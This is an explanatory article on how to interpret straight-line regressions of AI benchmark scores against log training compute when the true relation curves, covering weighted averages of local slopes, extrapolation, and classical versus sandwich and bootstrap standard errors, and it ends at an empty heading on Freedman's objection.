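# Interpreting linear fits of AI capability against compute when the true relation is nonlinear

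## What a linear fit of capability against compute is

A linear fit of AI capability against compute is a straight line fitted to a scatter plot in which each point is an AI model. The horizontal axis shows how much arithmetic went into training the model, and the vertical axis shows how well it does on a test. Forecasters usually report the slope as a gain per tenfold increase in compute. Many also extend the line past the last point to estimate the ability of models that nobody has trained yet.

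The true relation may well be curved, and with a few dozen scattered points, a gentle curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Statistical software will return a slope and a margin of error either way. Interpreting those numbers when the relation is curved requires defining some terms, starting with the points.

### The points and the two axes

Each point is one model, and its position on the horizontal axis is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOPS, with a capital S, normally means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed.) Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and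 GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost 10,000 times as much.

Many developers keep the figure to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI runs a public database of AI models and has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in it. The database's guide, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, describes two main methods. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, times the hours they ran, times their top speed, times the share of that speed that training really achieves (typically 30–50%). The other method counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each parameter costs about two operations every time the model reads a token, a short piece of text. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs twice as much again. That makes six operations in all, so

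compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text × passes over the text.

For Meta's Llama 2-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³. Other estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for its most confident estimates and a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones. Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from benchmark scores, and it warns analysts to exclude those models from any study of scores against compute. A fit that included them would partly recover the curve used to estimate their compute.

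The vertical axis can be any measure of capability. The simplest is the percentage of questions a model gets right on one benchmark (a standard test). Forecasters also use composite scales such as the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Another option, from the evaluation group METR, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

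The table shows a few rows of Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 23.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.0 | 42% |
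| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 24.9 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 24.9 | 45% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 | 51% |

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher here, but the correlation is loose. Two versions of Llama with the same compute scored 7 points apart, and DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 by 9 points with about a twentieth of the compute.

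### Why compute goes on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. The step from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP is as wide as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the second adds a thousand times as many operations. The chart would be unreadable on a linear axis. If that axis were 20 centimetres long, with GPT-4 at the right-hand end, GPT-2 would sit about a fiftieth of a millimetre from the left edge.

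The logarithmic scale also suits how compute grows and how estimates of it go wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one tenfold step roughly every 17 months. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about half a tenfold step, whatever the model's size.

With compute on this scale, the forecaster fits the equation

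score = a + b × log₁₀(compute).

Someone who reports "b points per tenfold step" is claiming that models with ten times the compute score b points higher on average, regardless of how much compute the step starts from. This constant gain makes the relation linear. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reported about 12 percentage points per tenfold step on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a gain of roughly one standard deviation of human ability, "with big error bars", per tenfold step in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

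### A straight line already means diminishing returns

If Denain's figure of 12 points is right, gaining 12 points takes ten times the compute, gaining 24 takes a hundred times, and gaining 36 takes a thousand times. In general, a gain of Δ points requires 10^(Δ/b) times the compute. At a compute level of C, one more operation adds b / (C × ln 10) points, where ln 10 ≈ 2.3. An operation added to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore adds one ten-thousandth as many points as an operation added to a run of 10²¹ FLOP.

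Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) proposes the name "log-x chart" for a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one. A straight line on such a chart can make slow growth look fast. The essay contrasts this with the familiar chart of Moore's law, the long doubling trend in the number of transistors on a chip, where the logarithmic axis is vertical and makes exponential growth look modest. Its companion essay, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), notes that the improvements from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were obvious, but each took about 70 times more compute. Progress per year could still be fast because developers were multiplying their compute so quickly.

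A straight line has a different meaning if the vertical axis is also a logarithm. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute for two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds a straight line "reasonably accurate" over about four tenfold increases in compute. A slope of γ means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^γ. The returns to compute, measured in hours, diminish only if γ is below 1.

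Whether a relation is linear depends on the axes. From here on, "linear" means that capability plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line, and "nonlinear" means that it is a curve. If the curve bends upwards, later tenfold increases in compute add more capability than earlier ones, and if it bends downwards, they add less.

Real data are likely to show some curvature. Denain's 12 points apply only above 10²⁴ FLOP, since most models below that level did little better than guessing. No model can score above 100%, so a rising trend must eventually flatten. Forethought notes that benchmark results often look quite straight between about 20% and 80% but form an S-shape over the whole range.

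### The curve, the scatter and the fitted line

Write x for the logarithm of a model's compute and Y for its score. The conditional mean is the average score of all models, of the kind under study, that have compute x:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Here E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "given that". The function μ(x) can have any shape, such as a line or an S-curve. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that the conditional mean μ(x) predicts Y from x with the smallest possible average squared error. Ideally, a forecaster would know μ(x) itself.

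Individual models scatter around it, and the noise is the distance between a model's score and the conditional mean at its level of compute:

ε = Y − μ(x).

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, call this variation "noise" rather than the more usual "error", because it would remain even if someone knew the true curve exactly. For AI models, it includes everything other than compute that affects a score, such as better data, newer methods and luck on the test. Part of the gap between DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 is noise in this sense, although an engineer could probably explain much of it. Berk and colleagues also point out that putting one variable on the horizontal axis implies nothing about cause. The slope compares different models trained with different amounts of compute, so it may not match the gain from training one particular model for longer.

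Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the standard way to choose a line. For n models it picks the values of a and b that make the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − a − b xᵢ)².

The answer has a closed form. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages of compute (in logarithms) and score, the slope and intercept are

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)², and a = ȳ − b x̄.

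The slope b is the rise in the line per tenfold increase in compute. The intercept a is the line's height at x = 0, so, unlike the slope, it depends on where the analyst places the zero. OLS fits a line to any set of points in which compute varies, whether or not μ(x) is straight.

When μ(x) does curve, a point can miss the line for two reasons. Suppose OLS had unlimited data from the same population of models. It would settle on a fixed line, α + βx, the best linear approximation. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split a model's distance from that line into two parts:

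Y − (α + βx) = η(x) + ε.

The nonlinearity η(x) is the gap between the true curve and the line at that level of compute, and ε is the noise from before. A chart of real models shows only the sum of the two.

A confidence interval is a margin around the fitted slope that allows for the luck of the sample. For 30 models the usual 95% interval is

b ± 2.05 × SE(b),

where SE(b), the standard error, estimates how much the slope would vary from one sample of models to another. If the method works as advertised, 95% of the intervals computed in this way, over many samples, contain the slope they aim at. The standard error that most software prints by default rests on two assumptions, that μ(x) is a straight line and that the noise is equally large at every level of compute.

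Extrapolation, finally, is prediction at a level of compute x₀ outside the range of the data. The arithmetic is the same as for any other point on the line:

predicted score = a + b x₀, with x₀ below the smallest xᵢ or above the largest.

### An invented example

An artificial case makes these quantities easier to follow, because the truth is known from the start. Everything in it is made up. Let x = log₁₀(FLOP) − 23, so that x = 0 means 10²³ FLOP and each unit of x is one tenfold step. The true mean score, in points, is

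μ(x) = 40 + 10x − x².

Thirty models are evenly spaced from x = −2 to x = 2 (10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP), so each has about 1.37 times the compute of the one before. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 points at every level of compute. If it is normally distributed, about two in three models score within 5 points of μ(x).

Over this range the mean rises from 16 points at the bottom to 40 in the middle and 56 at the top. The curve bends mildly, with each tenfold increase in compute adding a little less than the last. The formula keeps the arithmetic short, but it is not a theory of AI. Its curve peaks at 10²⁸ FLOP and then falls, which nobody expects of real models.

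The forecaster sees the thirty points but not the formula, and wants to predict the mean score at 10²⁷ FLOP, where x = 4. That is 100 times the compute of the largest model in the data, or nearly three years of growth at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates. These distances are realistic, since the data cover roughly the range of compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the target is close to the current frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites New York Times figures that put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. The forecaster is much like someone in 2023 who had GPT-4 as the latest point and wanted to predict scores in 2026.

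OLS gives this forecaster a slope, an interval around the slope, and a predicted score at x = 4. Because all three come from one calculation, a narrow interval can make the prediction seem reliable, so it is safer to assess each one separately.

The true curve is steeper at low compute than at high compute, so it has no single slope, and the fitted slope b must be some kind of summary of the curve's many slopes.

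The confidence interval for the slope b describes how much b would vary if we fitted the line to a different sample of thirty models. A sample of thirty thousand models would shrink the interval to about a thirtieth of its width, but the true curve would be just as nonlinear.

Does the line predict? That depends on what μ(x) does between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, where the forecaster has no models at all.

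## What the fitted slope measures when the true relation is curved

### The line that OLS aims at

Even when no straight line is correct, OLS has a definite target, the best linear approximation α + βx that it would reach with unlimited data. Its coefficients are the a and b that minimise the average squared miss,

E[(Y − a − bX)²].

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions,

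E[Y − a − bX] = 0 and E[X(Y − a − bX)] = 0,

and their solution is

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), α = E[Y] − β E[X].

Here Var(X) is the variance of log compute across models, and Cov(X, Y) is the covariance of log compute with the score, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. These are the sample formulas with population averages in place of sums, and the derivation doesn't require μ(x) to be a straight line.

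The same line is also the closest one to the true curve. Because Y = μ(X) + ε, and the noise averages zero at every level of compute, expanding the square leaves no cross term:

E[(Y − a − bX)²] = E[(μ(X) − a − bX)²] + E[ε²].

The last term is the same for every line, so the a and b that bring the line closest to the scores also bring it closest to μ(X). *Linear Model and Extensions* states this as a theorem. "Closest" means closest on average over the population, so levels of compute with many models count for more.

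In the invented example, let the population be models spread evenly from x = −2 to x = 2. The mean of x is then 0, the mean of x² is 4/3, and the two have no covariance because the range is symmetric. The best linear approximation to 40 + 10x − x² is therefore

38.67 + 10x.

The true mean lies 1.33 points above this line in the middle of the range and 2.67 points below it at each end. (Thirty evenly spaced models with no noise would give 38.57 + 10x, since they sit slightly further out on average than a continuous spread.)

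The idea of treating least squares as an approximation goes back at least to White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, credit White with warning that polynomials fitted by least squares are not Taylor series, which match a curve's height and slope at one chosen point. A straight line is a polynomial, so β need not equal the local slope at any point the forecaster had in mind.

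Buja and colleagues quote the statistician David Freedman, who doubted that applied workers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". They reply that the slope of the closest line isn't the wrong parameter but needs a useful interpretation. Kunievsky (2025) points out in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* that being the closest line is not enough, because a line can be close to a curve in height and still be a poor guide to its steepness. In the example, the line is never more than 2.67 points from the true mean, but the local slope, 10 − 2x, falls from 14 points per tenfold step at the bottom of the range to 6 at the top. A reported slope of 10 points per tenfold step is therefore off by 4 points at either end.

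### Line, nonlinearity and noise

A model's score differs from the best linear approximation by the nonlinearity η(x) plus the noise ε. Suppose a model at 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60, where the line is at 58.67, the nonlinearity is −2.67, and the noise is +4. A forecaster who sees only the chart would think the model beat expectations by 1.33 points, when it beat the average model with the same compute by 4.

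Some facts about these parts hold by construction, whatever the data look like:

E[η(X)] = 0, E[X η(X)] = 0, and E[ε f(X)] = 0 for any function f with finite variance.

The noise ε is uncorrelated with any function of compute alone, including the nonlinearity η, but η is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with x itself. As Berk and colleagues stress, the total deviation from the line, η + ε, averages zero over the whole population but averages η(x) among models at one level of compute.

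In every OLS fit with an intercept, the residuals (the vertical distances from the fitted line) have zero correlation with log compute, so a zero correlation is no evidence that the relation is straight. Curvature shows up as a bow in the residuals. In the example, they average +1 point across the middle two tenfold steps and −1 across the outer two. With thirty models and noise of 5 points, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8, so the bow would often go unnoticed. The nonlinearity accounts for only about 5% of the variance around the line.

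### An average of slopes between pairs of models

The fitted slope has an exact interpretation that requires no curve at all. Draw a line through every pair of models in the data and note its slope. The OLS slope is the average of all these slopes, with each pair weighted by the square of its horizontal distance:

b = Σ wᵢₖ (yᵢ − yₖ)/(xᵢ − xₖ), with wᵢₖ = (xᵢ − xₖ)² / Σ (xᵢ − xₖ)²,

where both sums run over pairs. The algebra is short. Multiplying each slope by its squared distance leaves (xᵢ − xₖ)(yᵢ − yₖ), and the sum of that product over all pairs is n times the numerator of the usual OLS formula. The sum of squared distances is n times the denominator. Buja and colleagues trace the identity back to an article that Jacobi published in Latin in 1841.

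The six models in the earlier GPQA Diamond table make fifteen pairs. Llama 2-70B and DeepSeek-V2 used similar amounts of compute but scored 17 points apart, so the line through them rises by an implausible 186 points per tenfold increase in compute. That pair gets 0.06% of the weight. The line from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, the two models furthest apart in compute, rises by 15.6 points per tenfold increase and gets 20%. The line from DeepSeek-V2 to GPT-4 falls by 6.8 points and gets about 13%. The two Llama models with equal compute have no defined slope between them, and their pair gets zero weight. The weighted average over all the pairs is 7.2 points per tenfold increase. Six hand-picked models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation applies to larger samples.

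Squared distance is a sensible weight because distant pairs give more precise slopes. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope between two models d tenfold steps apart has a standard deviation of 7.07/d. In the invented example, this standard deviation is 51 points per tenfold step for neighbours and 1.8 for the two end models. The end pair gets 841 times the weight of a neighbouring pair, which equals the ratio of their precisions (inverse variances).

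Even when the true relation is curved, a slope of 10 means that, on a weighted average across pairs of models, the model with more compute scored 10 points higher per tenfold increase in compute. The slope does not show where in the compute range those gains occurred.

### An average of local slopes

*On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics* (Yitzhaki, 1996) proves that the OLS slope is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes and gives the weight on each level of compute.

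The derivation starts from the fact that the noise has no covariance with compute, so β = Cov(X, μ(X))/Var(X). The height of the curve at X is its height at the bottom of the range plus all the climbing it does on the way up to X. A stretch of the curve just above the point t contributes to a model's expected score only if that model has X > t. Adding up the stretches gives

Cov(X, μ(X)) = ∫ μ′(t) E[(X − μ_X) 1{X > t}] dt,

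where μ′(t) is the local slope at t, μ_X is the mean of log compute, and 1{X > t} equals 1 for models above t and 0 for the rest. Dividing by the variance gives

β = ∫ μ′(t) w(t) dt, with w(t) = E[X − μ_X | X > t] P(X > t) / Var(X).

The weights are never negative, and they add up to one. Heckman and Pinto (2022) derive the second property in their lecture slides *Revised Yitzhaki* by applying the identity to a straight line. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller note that Yitzhaki gave no formal proof, and they supply one that covers curves with kinks and compute levels with gaps between them. They also show that the weights rise to a single peak at the mean of X and then fall back to zero, and that they depend only on how compute is distributed. Two benchmarks run on the same set of models therefore have the same weights. If log compute is normally distributed, w(t) is its density, and β is the local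 slope averaged over models.

For compute spread evenly over a range of half-width h, with t measured from the centre, the pieces are easy to work out. A share (h − t)/(2h) of models lies above t, their average distance above the mean is (h + t)/2, and the variance is h²/3. So

w(t) = 3(h² − t²) / (4h³).

This is a parabola that peaks in the middle and vanishes at both edges. With h = 2, as in the example, the four tenfold steps get these shares:

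| Range of compute (FLOP) | Rise in the true mean (points) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 13 | 16% |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 11 | 34% |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 9 | 34% |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 7 | 16% |

The weighted average of the four rises is 10, which equals the fitted slope. The simple average and the local slope at the centre are also 10 because the example is symmetric.

Forecasters care most about the top of the range, but the slope there has little influence on the fit, so a fitted slope is a poor way to detect a recent change in the returns to compute. If the mean score rose 10 points per tenfold increase in compute up to 10²⁴ FLOP and then stopped rising, the best-fit line through models from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP would still have a slope of 8.4. If the gain instead doubled to 20 points in the last tenfold increase, the slope would be only 11.6.

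There is a statistical reason to give the edges little weight. Kunievsky proves that, among a broad class of weighted averages of local slopes, the OLS average can be estimated most precisely, provided the noise is equally large everywhere. The slope near the top is hard to estimate precisely. In the example, a line through only the eight models above 10²⁴ FLOP would have a standard error of 5.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 0.8 for the line through all thirty.

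The sign of β is more reliable than its size. β is a weighted average of the true curve's slopes, and no weight is negative, so β must be positive if the curve rises everywhere. If the curve rises and then falls, β can be zero even if capability depends strongly on compute. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that a fitted quadratic's implied slope at some levels of compute can put negative weight on parts of the true curve, so the quadratic may turn downwards even where the true curve keeps rising.

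In regressions of household spending on income, the weights fall heavily on the slopes of high-income groups, which Yitzhaki thought undesirable for welfare analysis. Raw compute is even more skewed than income. If the forecaster in the example plotted scores against FLOP instead of its logarithm, about 85% of the weight would fall between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 16% on the log scale.

### Influential models at the edges

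Textbooks warn that points at the ends of the range have the most influence on a fitted line, which seems to contradict weights that vanish there. The usual measure of this influence is leverage, the amount by which the line's height at a model's level of compute moves when that model's score rises by one point. For a straight line it is

1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ (xⱼ − x̄)².

The thirty models in the example have an average leverage of 0.067. The models at either end have a leverage of 0.127 each, and those in the middle have 0.033. Raising the largest model's score by 10 points would increase the slope by 0.47, while raising a middle model's score by the same amount would change the slope by less than 0.02.

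Both facts are true because a model and a stretch of curve are different things. Changing one model's score moves one point. Making the curve steeper over a short stretch raises every model above that stretch. The weight on the gap between two neighbouring models is the width of the gap times the combined pull, on the slope, of all the models above it:

weight of gap = width × Σ (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ (xⱼ − x̄)²,

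where the upper sum runs over models above the gap and the lower sum over all of them. Only the largest model lies above the last gap. It pulls hard, but it is alone, and the gap gets 0.6% of the weight. Fifteen models lie above the middle gap, and together they give it 5%.

A forecaster should worry about a single odd result at the frontier, such as one with a badly estimated compute figure, because it can tilt the fitted line. A real change in the curve's steepness near the frontier will barely change the fitted slope until more models have been trained beyond it.

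Anyone with the data can calculate the weights with standard regression software, and Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend that researchers always plot them. To find the share of the weight on the top tenfold step, a researcher can replace every x below 10²⁴ FLOP with the value at 10²⁴ and regress the result on the original x. The slope of that regression is the share.

### The slope depends on which models are in the data

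Because the weights come from the distribution of compute, a different set of models gives a different slope, even with the same true curve. Suppose one team studies models spread evenly between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, and another studies models between 10²³ and 10²⁵. Both sets follow the example curve. The first team's best line rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the second team's rises 8. Neither team has made a mistake, and both slopes would stay the same with unlimited data from the same ranges.

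Examining either data set more closely would do little to reveal the curve. The gap between a quadratic curve and its best-fitting line is proportional to the square of the range, so it is a quarter as large over two tenfold steps of compute as over four. Each team's line is within 0.67 points of the true mean everywhere, a difference that would be very hard to detect with 5 points of noise. Buja and colleagues note more generally that a linear model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range.

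The fitted slope also depends on how the models are distributed within the compute range. If the data again run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but models become steadily more common towards the top, starting from none at the bottom, the slope is 9.2 instead of 10. The slope fitted to a database can therefore fall as large models are added, even if the relation between compute and capability does not change.

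Buja and colleagues prove that the fitted slope depends on the distribution of the horizontal variable if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear. Their companion paper, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), builds on this result by defining a regression summary as "well-specified" if its value is the same for every acceptable distribution of that variable. Forecasters can check for this dependence by fitting separate lines to the lower and upper parts of the compute range and comparing the slopes. They need standard errors to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

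Such differences in slope are easy to misinterpret. Berk and colleagues imagine an analyst who regresses income on education and finds different slopes for men and women. Income might follow the same curve for both groups, with men and women at different points on it. The same could happen in a comparison of open-weight and proprietary AI models. If the open models were mostly below 10²³ FLOP and the proprietary ones mostly above, the slopes of 12 and 8 could suggest that open developers get more out of each tenfold increase in compute, even though in the example both groups get exactly the same gain at any given level of compute.

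A slope therefore means little without the range of compute the models cover and how they are spread across it. A complete report would be "ten points per tenfold increase in compute, for models spread evenly between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP." Denain's estimate of 12 points for GPQA Diamond did come with a range, since it applied only above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What fails with several regressors

Forecasters often add other variables to the regression, such as a model's release date, to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. If the conditional mean is nonlinear, the coefficient on compute can be very different from the gain per tenfold increase in compute "holding date fixed", which is how they describe it.

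When the regression includes other variables, the coefficient on compute can still be read as an average of slopes between pairs of points, but in a weaker sense. Buja and colleagues first adjust compute and score by subtracting what a linear regression on the other variables would predict for each, then take the slopes between pairs of adjusted points. Even after adjusting for date, the two models in a pair need not have the same date, so the comparison does not hold the other variables fixed in the ordinary sense.

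Yitzhaki's theorem needs an extra condition, which Kunievsky works out. Write Z for the control variables and m(Z) for the average log compute of models with those controls. Let Δ(Z) be the gap between m(Z) and its own best linear approximation. The coefficient on compute is

β = [Cov(Y, X − m(Z)) + Cov(Y, Δ(Z))] / [E[Var(X | Z)] + Var(Δ(Z))].

If average compute is linear in the controls, Δ(Z) is zero everywhere and β is an average of local slopes at fixed Z, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. If average compute is nonlinear in the controls, the extra variance in the denominator shrinks the contribution of compute towards zero, and the second covariance adds a term that may be unrelated to compute. Neither problem arises if the score is linear in both compute and the controls.

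A second invented example shows how large the damage can be. Let z measure release date, from −1 at the start of a period to 1 at the end, with models released evenly in between. Average log compute is 23 + 2z + z², so its growth speeds up, and models of the same date vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score is 40 + 10z + 5z² and depends on date alone. Compute has no effect whatever. A regression of score on log compute and date nevertheless gives compute a coefficient of

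0.444 / (0.25 + 0.089) ≈ 1.3 points per tenfold step.

The linear term in date cannot capture the acceleration in scores. Compute accelerated too, so its coefficient picks up that acceleration. Adding z² as a control would reduce the coefficient on compute to zero. Kunievsky's simulations include a similar case, in which a variable with no true effect has a coefficient of −0.51.

A related problem arises when an analyst interprets several coefficients at once, such as those on indicators for different training methods. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) shows that the coefficient on one treatment can include the effects of the others, again because a linear regression misses nonlinear dependence among the explanatory variables.

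One safe option is to replace the date with a separate indicator for each release year. Average compute is then automatically linear in the controls, because each year has its own average. The coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes within years, with more weight on years in which compute varied more among models. It can differ considerably from the slope across all years, since each year covers a narrower range of compute. Linearity is also no longer guaranteed if the analyst adds a second set of indicators, such as one for each developer. For those cases, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend checking whether squares and products of the controls help predict compute. If they do, the coefficient on compute may no longer be an average of its local slopes.

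## What the confidence interval around the slope covers

The forecaster with thirty models and compute as the only explanatory variable might estimate a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 11.7. The interval is for β, the slope of the best linear approximation. In the example β is 10, so this interval contains it.

The forecaster may well want a different number, such as the local slope at the top of the data (6 at 10²⁵ FLOP) or the average gain over the next two tenfold steps (4). Both lie well outside the interval. More models from the same range would not help, because the interval would only narrow around 10, to about 10 ± 0.16 with 3,000 models.

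### Why the slope differs from sample to sample

The fitted slope misses β by

b − β = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(ηᵢ + εᵢ) / S, where S = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Each model moves the slope in proportion to its vertical distance from the best linear approximation times its horizontal distance from the average model. The vertical distance combines noise and the nonlinearity η, and both contribute to the slope's sampling error. Although η is a fixed function of compute, its contribution varies between samples because each sample contains models at different levels of compute.

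Without noise, every model on the example curve scores exactly μ(x), but the fitted slope still depends on which models are sampled. Five models at 10²¹, 3.2 × 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP give a slope of 10.97, while five at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP give 9.03. This extra variation would disappear if the relation were a straight line or if every sample had the same compute values.

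Curvature mainly makes the estimate of β more variable, and this variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, just as the variation from noise does. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) blame the phrase "model bias" for the common misunderstanding that curvature biases the estimate.

For large samples the two contributions simply add up:

Var(b) ≈ E[(X − μ_X)² σ²(X)] / (n Var(X)²) + E[(X − μ_X)² η(X)²] / (n Var(X)²),

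where σ²(X) is the variance of the noise at compute X. For thirty random draws from the evenly spread population of the example, the noise part is 0.625 and the nonlinearity part is 0.056. The square root of their sum is 0.83, and curvature accounts for about 8% of the variance. (Exact even spacing, as in the original thirty, would make these figures slightly smaller.)

### The classical standard error and the sandwich

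The forecaster can't observe η or ε, only the residuals rᵢ. The classical standard error, the software default, starts by averaging their squares, with n − 2 in place of n because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers:

s² = Σ rᵢ² / (n − 2).

The standard error is then

SE(b) = s / √S.

This formula partly accounts for curvature, because the residuals include the nonlinearity. In the example, s² is about 26.4, of which 25 is noise and 1.4 is curvature, and the standard error is √(26.4/40) ≈ 0.81. But the formula treats the residuals as equally large all along the line. The example curve is furthest from the line at the two ends of the range, where models affect the slope most, so the formula understates the nonlinearity part of the slope's variance by about a third.

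The sandwich standard error pairs each miss with the compute level at which it occurred:

SE(b)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² rᵢ² / S².

With several explanatory variables, the squared residuals appear in the middle of a product, between two copies of the same matrix, which is why the formula is called the sandwich estimator. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of the variance at its level of compute, but the formula averages over many of them, and White showed that the result is correct in large samples. Econometricians call the formula "heteroskedasticity-consistent", meaning that it works when the noise is uneven. Buja and colleagues consider the label unfortunate, because White also proved that the formula works when the mean is curved, provided that the compute values are random draws too.

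In the example the sandwich gives 0.83. Multiplying either standard error by 2.05 gives an interval of roughly 8.3 to 11.7.

Uneven noise can separate the classical and sandwich standard errors much more than this mild curve does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points in the middle two tenfold steps and 6.4 points in the outer two, its average variance is still 25. The classical standard error stays at 0.81, but the sandwich standard error rises to 0.99. If the larger noise is in the middle instead, the sandwich standard error falls to 0.62. This pattern is plausible for a benchmark with a floor and a ceiling, where scores bunch together at both ends.

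### Two bootstraps

A bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The pairs bootstrap uses the thirty models as a stand-in for the population. The computer picks thirty models at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and about eleven don't appear at all. Each model keeps its own compute and score. The computer fits a line to them, records the slope, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The standard deviation of the recorded slopes is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them can serve as an interval.

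In the pairs bootstrap, the mix of compute levels changes from one resample to the next, as it would in fresh samples, so the variation in the resampled slopes properly includes the part caused by the curve. Buja and colleagues prove that the sandwich estimator is the limit of the pairs bootstrap, suitably rescaled, as the size of each resample grows while the original data stay fixed. They also note that David Freedman, who later criticized this kind of inference, was surprised to find in 1981 that the bootstrap does not require the linear model to be correct.

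The residual bootstrap keeps the thirty compute values and the fitted line, draws residuals at random from the full set, and adds one to the line at each compute value. This random reassignment removes the curved pattern that nonlinearity leaves in the original residuals, so the artificial data scatter evenly around a straight line, as the classical formula assumes. Fogliato, Shrotriya and Kuchibhotla (2021) point out in *maars* that the residual bootstrap therefore reproduces the classical standard error and is invalid under the same conditions.

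### A case where the two errors disagree

In the example, the classical error is less than 2% too small. The gaps are much larger in a real data set used by Buja and colleagues, who regress the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six features of the tract.

| Feature of the tract | Slope | Classical error | Sandwich error | Pairs bootstrap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
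| Median income ($1,000s) | −0.183 | 0.187 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Vacant (%) | 4.629 | 0.901 | 1.363 | 1.385 |
| Minority residents (%) | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Residential (%) | −0.050 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Commercial (%) | 0.737 | 0.273 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
| Industrial (%) | 0.905 | 0.321 | 0.592 | 0.577 |

The sandwich and bootstrap standard errors agree to within about 6%, but the classical standard error can be much too large or too small. The slope for industrial property is 2.8 classical standard errors from zero but only 1.5 sandwich standard errors. Most analysts would report the classical result as a clear finding. For median income, the classical error is larger than the sandwich error. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, even with 505 tracts. The published version of the paper includes a permutation test for each slope, and only the gap for industrial property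 is statistically significant.

Much of the disagreement between the two errors comes from long tails in the explanatory variables. In an earlier version of the paper, Buja and colleagues transformed each variable to spread its values roughly evenly over a fixed range. The gaps almost disappeared, with errors of 0.238 and 0.244 for industrial property. Log compute in the example is already evenly spread, which helps explain why its two errors agree. They are more likely to differ in a database where a few models used far more compute than the rest. Buja and colleagues expect the classical error to be too small more often than too large, since curvature and noise are often greatest at the extremes.

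### Freedman's objection

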